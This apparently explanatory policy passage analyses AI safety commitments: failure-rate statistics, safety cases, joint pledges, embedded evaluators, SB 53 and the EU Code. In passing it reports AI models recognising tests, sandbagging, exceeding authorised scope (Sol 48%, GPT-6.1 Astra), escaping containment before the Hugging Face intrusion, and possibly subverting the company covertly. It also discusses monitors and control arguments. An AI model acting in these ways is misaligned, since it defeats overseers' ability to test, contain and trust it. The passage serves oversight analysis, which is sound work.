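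OpenAI has since suggested a measure that depends less on the harness. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants to use perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set common thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Because the model isn't given a task, it has nothing to cheat on, but perplexity also can't measure what the model gains from better tools or a better memory. The result also depends on the text, so a developer could make its model look less advanced by choosing text that is harder to predict.

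Models also sometimes recognise tests, and may behave differently in them than in ordinary use.

Any promise based on scores also leaves out dangers that nobody knows how to score. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets capability thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria, including that the risk be measurable. It put sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, on a separate list for further research. It is hard to blame OpenAI for not setting a threshold it couldn't measure, but the result resembles the air-bag standard, which protected the people whose size matched the test dummy.

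### How many clean tests would be enough

Even a perfect test has trouble with rare events, because a short run without failures is what one would expect whether the risk is tiny or merely small. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

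(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a record this long with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A developer that promises to stop 99 of every 100 attacks therefore needs to see about 300 attacks in a row fail to claim this with 95% confidence. After only 100, the true rate of successful attacks could still be three times what it promised. Even the failure rate of one in a million in the bottom row may be too high, because if customers hold a billion conversations with a model in a year, it would still fail 1,000 times.

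OpenAI published Astra's results on a test, based on the Hugging Face intrusion, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%. Even 20 clean runs would be enough to show that Astra did better than Sol on this test, because a model with Sol's failure rate would almost never produce them. But they would leave an upper bound of about 14% on Astra's own failure rate, compared with 0.3% after 1,000 clean runs. The bound also wouldn't apply to the next model, and OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because that model exceeded its authorised scope.

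Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Testers may run 1,000 attacks that consist of 20 ideas in 50 wordings each. If all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the 1,000 attacks provide no more evidence than 20 would, and the bound is 14% instead of 0.3%. Real attackers also keep trying new ideas until one works.

It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show, by counting alone, that a developer's yearly chance of causing one is below 1%. Six developers with the same risk could pool their records and show this in 50 years, but only if their models stayed the same throughout, and a model now stays current for a few months. Any argument that the risk is low therefore has to rely on indirect evidence.

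### What a safety case adds

A safety case sets out that argument in a form others can challenge. It consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aviation and carmaking have since used them too. Anthropic has described the ideal safety case for AI as a checkable argument that ends in a bound on the probability of catastrophe, and thinks a full one could be hundreds of pages long.

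*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned trust as advisers. The inability argument is the simplest, but it stops working as models become more capable, which is when a developer with a conditional pause most needs an argument.

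For example, Acme, the invented developer, might want to keep training a model that can break into company networks. Its safety case could look like this:

- **Claim:** Training this model inside Acme creates no unacceptable risk of a break-in elsewhere.
- **Setting:** This version of the model only, on computers without live internet access.
- **Argument:** To cause harm, the model would have to escape its isolated environment and then avoid the monitors. Both are unlikely, and they would fail for different reasons.
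- **Evidence:** Nobody escaped in 300 independent attempts, and the monitors caught all of 300 staged escapes that they had not seen before.

Each set of trials gives an upper bound of about 1%. If the two barriers are independent, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 10,000 per attempt. Testing the whole system directly for that rate would take 30,000 clean trials, so Acme needs far fewer trials by testing the barriers separately. A critic can focus on whether the barriers are independent. If one configuration error can disable both, and Acme makes such an error once in 500 attempts, the risk is at least 1 in 500 however good the barriers are otherwise.

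A safety case also shifts the burden of proof, which Coglianese says can change how a performance-based rule works. As under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, an unclear result counts against the developer, so Acme would have to explain a time horizon somewhere between 11 and 270 hours. But the incentive not to declare that a threshold has been crossed becomes an incentive to find a weak argument convincing, so it still matters a great deal who judges the argument.

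### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The documentation would cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

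*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes the rules for challenging the safety case. Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If somebody finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run.

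That is a real improvement on a rule that lets the chief executive alone accept the remaining risk. When one person's veto can block a decision, it is harder to push it through because of enthusiasm or commercial pressure. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the guidelines describe what should happen but don't commit the company to doing it.

A dissent report also depends on employees who feel free to write one. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI accuses the three of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following the proper procedures, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de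 OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. The company denies that it fires people for raising concerns. Whichever side is right, employees who are afraid to speak are likely to soften their dissent reports.

Outsiders will test part of the argument. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against the company. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess:

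- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These are much easier to contest than a claim that a model is "safe". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Readers may therefore see Apollo's conclusions without the evidence behind them.

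### Objections from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York want AI developers to use safety cases but think that much of the current work uses the name without the method. Two of the papers that introduced safety cases to AI, one by Clymer and colleagues and the other *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), justify them by pointing to their use in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification no longer holds if developers abandon those industries' practices.

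Their main objection is that much of the work on AI safety cases starts too late. It begins with a finished model and argues that the model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one piece of evidence. For an AI model, those decisions would include what data to train it on and whether to choose a design whose reasoning people can read.

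OpenAI's proposal partly answers this, because it would require the argument while training is still under way. But it covers only reinforcement learning, not the earlier choice of design and initial training on text, or later use by customers. AI also differs from aircraft in that an engineer can often predict how a thicker blade will behave, whereas nobody can reliably predict how a change in training data will affect a model's aims. AI developers may have to rely on tests more heavily than aircraft makers do because they understand their systems less well.

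Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to confirm a decision it has already made. Some published AI examples also leave out the reasoning. One template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. A dissent report should help with this if its writer has the time and access to do more than proofread.

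Deciding which harms belong in the document is a harder problem. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches that level, and who decides. Carmakers can start from an international standard that helps them derive specific safety requirements. AI developers have no equivalent yet, so each one chooses which hazards to consider, sets the acceptable risk and then argues that it has met its own limit.

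Feakins and colleagues point to a British principle that any remaining risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This avoids promising the impossible, but a developer that wants to release a model could easily decide that further work costs too much. Their more practical suggestion is a hazard log, which lists every known danger and who must deal with it. An embedded evaluator could check each month whether those people had done the work, even while experts disagreed about the overall risk.

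## Promises made jointly by several developers

Each AI developer sets its own limit on acceptable risk, so a careful developer may lose customers to a careless one. A joint promise could remove that disadvantage and let outsiders compare the companies against a single text. Leading developers have signed at least three such promises, at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House again in September 2026.

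### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, the month OpenAI announced its compute pledge, seven companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack the companies' models to find flaws (red-teaming), protecting the models' weights and helping users recognise AI-made images.

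The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not apply to a company's next model if that model was slightly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. In September the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether the companies kept their word by splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The team searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only where they found enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator before the team settled their disagreements. The two had agreed on 76% of the scores, but they would have agreed on about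 half by chance if each had scored at random.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic was one point behind, too small a gap to mean much. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored nothing. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9% in one place, but their company scores support the lower figure. Three companies met two of the three indicators each and two others met one, which makes 8 points out of 48.)

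### Whether the kind of promise matters

Most of the eight commitments fall fairly clearly on one part of the chain from budget to harm.

| Commitment | Closest kind | How the 16 companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Research on risks to society | Input | 2 showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | Input | None showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
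| Red-teaming | Process | 2 had covered every type of risk listed |
| Sharing information | Process | 53% on average |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | Process | 34% on average |
| Public reporting | Process | All 16 reported what their models can do |
| Protecting model weights | Process | 17% on average |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | Result | 92% on average |

No company promised an outcome outright, such as that nobody would steal its weights. The promise to mark AI-made content comes closest, because anyone can check whether the mark is there. Companies scored far higher on it than on protecting weights or rewarding outsiders, partly because half of them made no audio or image models and most of those got the points automatically. But the eight that made such models still averaged 84%. Six of the eight help run a coalition that maintains an industry standard for these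 marks, so they had an agreed method to follow.

Otherwise, the kind of promise explains little about how companies scored. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, but only two had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government. Companies seem to have scored well where evidence was easy to publish or helped sales, as with reports on what a model can do, which also advertise it.

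A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, but the company may still have done the work. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it guards its model weights. Still, for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

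A point can also give a misleading picture of a company's conduct. OpenAI got one for advancing AI safety research, although it had disbanded its Superalignment team seven months before the cut-off. Because the indicator is yes-or-no, a company would get the same point for devoting 1% of its compute to safety research as for devoting a fifth. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

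The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a report within, say, six months on what they did to meet each commitment.

### The Seoul commitments

The promises made in Seoul in May 2024 went much further. Sixteen companies, among them Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, commits each company to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promises a conditional pause, agreeing "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below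 its thresholds.

The companies share the wording of the promise, but each sets its own thresholds, with advice from its government where appropriate, and judges whether a model has crossed them. They promised "sufficient resources" without naming an amount, and reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with the promise to stop, because it lets the company continue when it cannot tell how careful its rivals are. Anthropic did publish its reasons, as the Seoul text calls for.

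METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 frameworks published as of December 2025. Four more companies had signed up by then, but ten of the 12 frameworks came from the original 16 signatories. The other six (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute) were missing from the list ten months after the deadline, so at most ten of the 16 met it.

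METR also recorded what each framework contains, which gives a rough idea of how specific they are.

| Element | Among the 12 frameworks | Among the 16 original signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 8 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 6 |
| All three | 6 | 6 |

About a year and a half after Seoul, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had published something close to what all 16 had promised. A framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily break the promise, because the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on estimates of risk. But a promise to stop development is less open to interpretation, and ten of the 16 had published no conditions under which they would stop.

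Some of the existing thresholds are also weak. xAI describes thresholds it "may utilize". Meta asks what its model would "uniquely enable", so it could perhaps disregard a danger that a rival's model already poses. METR also notes that Cohere and Nvidia focus on risks in particular fields of use rather than only on catastrophes.

### A promise that waits for the others

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments have the same obligations even if their rivals don't comply. Competition from such rivals was Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its own promise to pause. The table below shows the problem for Acme, the invented developer, and one rival. Each pair of numbers gives the developers' overall results, with Acme's first. These results combine each developer's profit with the chance of a disaster that would hurt both.

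| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Acme slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Acme races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Acme does better by racing whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

Acme could instead make a matching pledge, promising to slow down only if its rival signs the same pledge. If both sign, both slow down and get 3. If either refuses, both race and get 1, as they would have anyway. Provided that both keep their word, signing can gain Acme 2 and can't leave it worse off. A promise with an exit clause, by contrast, binds Acme from the start and lets it decide later whether a rival's behaviour justifies leaving.

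The difficulty is making sure that both keep their word. A rival that signs and then races in secret gets 4, and Acme gets 0. Suppose inspectors catch the cheating early with probability *q*, after which both race and get 1. On average, cheating then brings the rival:

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 4 = 4 − 3*q*

A developer that cheats can expect less than the 3 it would get by honestly slowing down only if *q*, the chance that inspectors catch it, is more than one-third. Inspectors who catch half of all cheating would therefore be good enough in this example. If winning the race were worth 10 instead of 4, they would have to catch more than 78%.

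A matching pledge can fail even with good inspectors. If Acme is so far ahead that it expects 3.5 from a race, it has no reason to sign. With five developers, the pledge also has to specify how many signatures bring it into force. If all five must sign, any one of them can block it. If four are enough, each would prefer to be the one that stays out and keeps racing while the others slow down. And because signing commits a company to nothing until the pledge takes effect, a company could collect praise for signing a pledge it expects never to take effect.

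A proposal from 2026 applies the idea to individual researchers. They would pledge to stop making AI models more capable for a set number of months, but only if enough of their peers at the leading American and Chinese developers made the same pledge. Some might take leave, and others might come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies.

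Such a pledge wouldn't need a chief executive's consent, but the people who signed it could lose their jobs. Foreigners on a common American work visa would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Chinese researchers might risk more than their jobs. The threat of a walkout is also weakening as AI takes over more of the work. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, so a walkout would probably slow the company less than it would have two years earlier.

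### The calls for a shared slowdown

More than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a much less demanding statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers said that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not promise to slow down themselves, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause.

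Pachocki (2026) went further in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, writing that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI checks how its models behave in new situations mainly by monitoring their written reasoning, and he said this monitoring was becoming less reliable. He wants frameworks like OpenAI's to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Until then, he expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns.

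Shared bars of this kind would be a conditional pause with the same threshold for everyone, which the Seoul text lacks. But Pachocki does not say what a developer would have to show to meet one. He also says that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and adds that he isn't endorsing a great acceleration as the right collective choice. Acme is in the same position in the table. It would prefer that both developers slow down, but it races anyway.

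The following weekend, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

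The steps need not happen in order, but it makes sense to begin with evaluators, because a limit on progress does little good if a rival can secretly exceed it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. He committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what others did. The second is harder because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably under competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time well.

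Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is another rival, endorsed the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not prevent accidents inside a company, such as the escape that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

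In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, since a slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits the leader. It applies more to limits that developers negotiate among themselves than to embedded evaluators, who can publish embarrassing findings about the leader too.

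### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. They also promised internal controls.

The accord is a promise about process, so it belongs with the management standards. Published accounts of it mention no level of risk at which a company must stop, and it sets no share of compute for safety. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own procedures even if those procedures were weak. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments, for which nobody had arranged monitoring. But it is voluntary, and the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable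 control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns.

### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, with the terms at OpenAI described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and other accounts.

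| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with alignment colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who are not on an approved list |
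| Publishing | Anthropic cannot block a report, but may ask to remove narrow categories of information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information; Apollo can use what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Anthropic's terms for METR are close to what Amodei promised, but other evaluators get less favorable terms. UA.News describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top and the biosafety group SecureBio at the bottom, where evaluators need Anthropic's permission to publish. The exceptions may also matter more than they seem to, judging by the redactions in METR's October assessment.

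OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman said. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

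The other three assessments are narrow too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find faults in training runs, an arrangement that thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. METR will begin with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said when it announced these assessments that they supported its commitments under the accord. thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but clearly not the pledge. A joint promise can thus make an individual one easier to abandon. Altman had promised a particular depth of access, but 17 days later OpenAI could measure itself against the accord's looser text instead.

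The evaluators' independence is another problem. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer they have other significant business with.

Tom's Guide also reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. "Expect" may not amount to a pledge, and the sum is small for Anthropic. It averages $200 million a year, while Anthropic spent about $360 million on safety compute in the first half of 2026 alone, according to the rough estimate from its share filing. At that rate, Anthropic would reach $1 billion in about 17 months without adding to its existing work.

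Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Both companies let evaluators publish, but neither appears to have given them power to stop a training run. Publication could still be enough to support a matching pledge, because a rival needs to know about cheating more than it needs the evaluator to prevent it.

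For that purpose, though, evaluators have to see all of a company's training. METR's access at Anthropic may be broad enough. At OpenAI, METR's first assessment covers a single run, so METR could find nothing wrong with that run and not know that the company had started another.

As of early December 2026, the developers do not appear to have agreed on any common limit to the pace of AI. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pauses were unilateral. The White House and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline in his November essay, where he also asked for legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits on AI that builds its own successors.

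## Laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks

The White House accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it pays no fine. Under California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, large AI developers still write their own safety frameworks, but they break the law if they do not follow them. The European Union also relies on developers' own plans, though it requires more of them. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced AI models.

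### What SB 53 requires

The main duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The central part of the law, the State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires such a company to do four things:

1. **Publish a framework.** It must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it protects its models' weights and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally.
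2. **Follow the framework.**
3. **Report on each new model.** By the day of release, the developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. It must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from internal use.
4. **Make no misleading statements.** The ban covers materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk and about whether the developer follows its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

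A catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

That is little compared with the cost of a pause. Acme, the invented developer, stood to lose $4.5 billion from a nine-month pause, or $500 million a month. At that rate, it would earn back a $1 million penalty in about an hour and a half. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, but even if a court counted each day of the nine months as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $274 million, or 6% of the cost of pausing. A lawsuit could hurt Acme in other ways, for example by forcing it to hand over internal records.

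The act also bars developers from punishing employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection could help with promises that only insiders can check. But it doesn't cover reports to independent evaluators, so it might not have protected the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, partly over information the company said they had passed to an outside review group.

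SB 53 is a management standard because it requires developers to address certain topics in their plans but lets them decide how. For example, developers must describe how they set thresholds, but the law does not limit how dangerous a model may be. A framework with very high thresholds and modest safeguards would probably comply.

### A promise that the developer can rewrite

Under SB 53, a developer can drop a promise from its framework, but it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or accept the justification.

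In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, published a new policy and explained its reasons at length. SB 53 would require no more than that of a developer that removed a pause from its legal framework, so this rule prevents little.

The 30 days also seem to run from the change, so a developer may not have to give any warning. Suppose Acme's framework requires a pause and a model crosses the threshold on 1 March. The board deletes the pause on 2 March, releases the model on 3 March and publishes the new framework on 1 April. A court might object that the old framework was still on Acme's website on release day, and Acme would have to avoid misleading anyone in its report on the model. Still, a rule that changes take effect only 30 days after publication would be much safer.

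A developer cannot excuse a past violation by changing its framework afterward. If Acme releases the model on 1 March and deletes the pause from its framework the next day, it has still broken the law. SB 53 therefore works best against quiet failures to keep a promise. If OpenAI had put its 2023 compute pledge in such a framework, with a yearly amount, it would have had to supply the chips or publicly withdraw the pledge.

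### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach High for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, complained that the framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

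OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work alone for long periods, and that it had clarified this in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its experts' judgment, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for working autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

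OpenAI's reading makes some technical sense, since a model that soon gets stuck without help has fewer chances to do harm on its own. But OpenAI published that reading together with the model whose compliance depended on it. In contract disputes, courts often interpret unclear wording against whoever wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule, so a developer can benefit from its own unclear drafting. However, the law's good-faith exemption covers only statements, so an honest misreading of its framework would not excuse a failure by OpenAI to follow it.

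The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). As of early December, the state does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint, and the Midas Project itself cannot sue for the penalty.

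### What the EU Code adds

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the Code's chapter on safety and security as a minimum standard that may also influence practice outside Europe.

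The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is a management standard too, but it goes further than SB 53.

| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Describe how the company sets them | Set measurable levels of risk, usually including one that the model has not reached |
| If the risk is too high | Do whatever the framework prescribes | Do not proceed with development, release or use until the risk is acceptable |
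| If the framework changes | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Record how and why it changed; give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days |
| Cyberattack involving a model | Report if it meets the law's narrow definition of a critical incident | Report a serious breach within five days |
| Staff, money and compute | No requirement | "Appropriate" for the risk |

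The second row is in effect a conditional pause. The company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it would under SB 53, but it must justify them to the AI Office, include a safety margin and explain when its argument would no longer hold. A developer that wanted to continue because its rivals were careless would have to argue that the resulting risk was acceptable.

The Commission has had powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The Commission has had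 these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how willing it is to use them.

### "Appropriate" resources instead of a fixed share

The Code also regulates inputs by requiring each company's board and executives to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing severe risks. The European Commission lists staff, money, computing power and access to information, and requires that these resources be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models".

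The Code requires more safety work as a model's risk rises, whereas a spending pledge requires more as the developer's compute grows. If Acme pledges 20% of its compute to safety and then doubles its total compute, it must devote twice as much to safety even if its models are no more dangerous. Under the Code, Acme would have to do more if its next model could break into company networks, even if its budget stayed the same. Risk is a more sensible basis, but Acme makes the first judgment about how much safety work is appropriate.

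The Code may also do more than a spending pledge for the people who need the resources. Suppose Acme's testers ask for 40 units of compute to study a dangerous model and get 10. Acme could still keep its 20% pledge by spending 200 units on teaching chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Under the Code, Acme has to send the AI Office a report describing the resources it gave its testers, and officials could ask why it refused the other 30 units. The Code might help a team like Superalignment less, because the clause covers people who manage the risks of a company's models, and a company could argue that this excludes research on future superintelligence.

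Neither SB 53 nor the Code sets a minimum safety budget, and no American bill that would set one appears to have attracted much attention. The AI Futures Project's minimum share of compute is a proposal from researchers. SB 53 provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly to support safe AI, but only if the state funds the work, and it doesn't require developers to contribute.

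### What OpenAI placed under legal duty

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

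The table shows which of OpenAI's earlier rules and promises appear in the legal document.

| Rule or promise | In the May 2026 document? |
|---|---|
| Definition of Critical cyber ability | Yes, almost unchanged, as "Tier 3" |
| No release if the remaining risk is too high | Yes, as OpenAI judges it |
| Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | No; OpenAI may approve further development if it finds the risk acceptable |
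| Special safeguards against misaligned models at High cyber risk | No |
| Right to lower safeguards if a rival is careless | No |
| A fifth of the compute secured by July 2023 | No |

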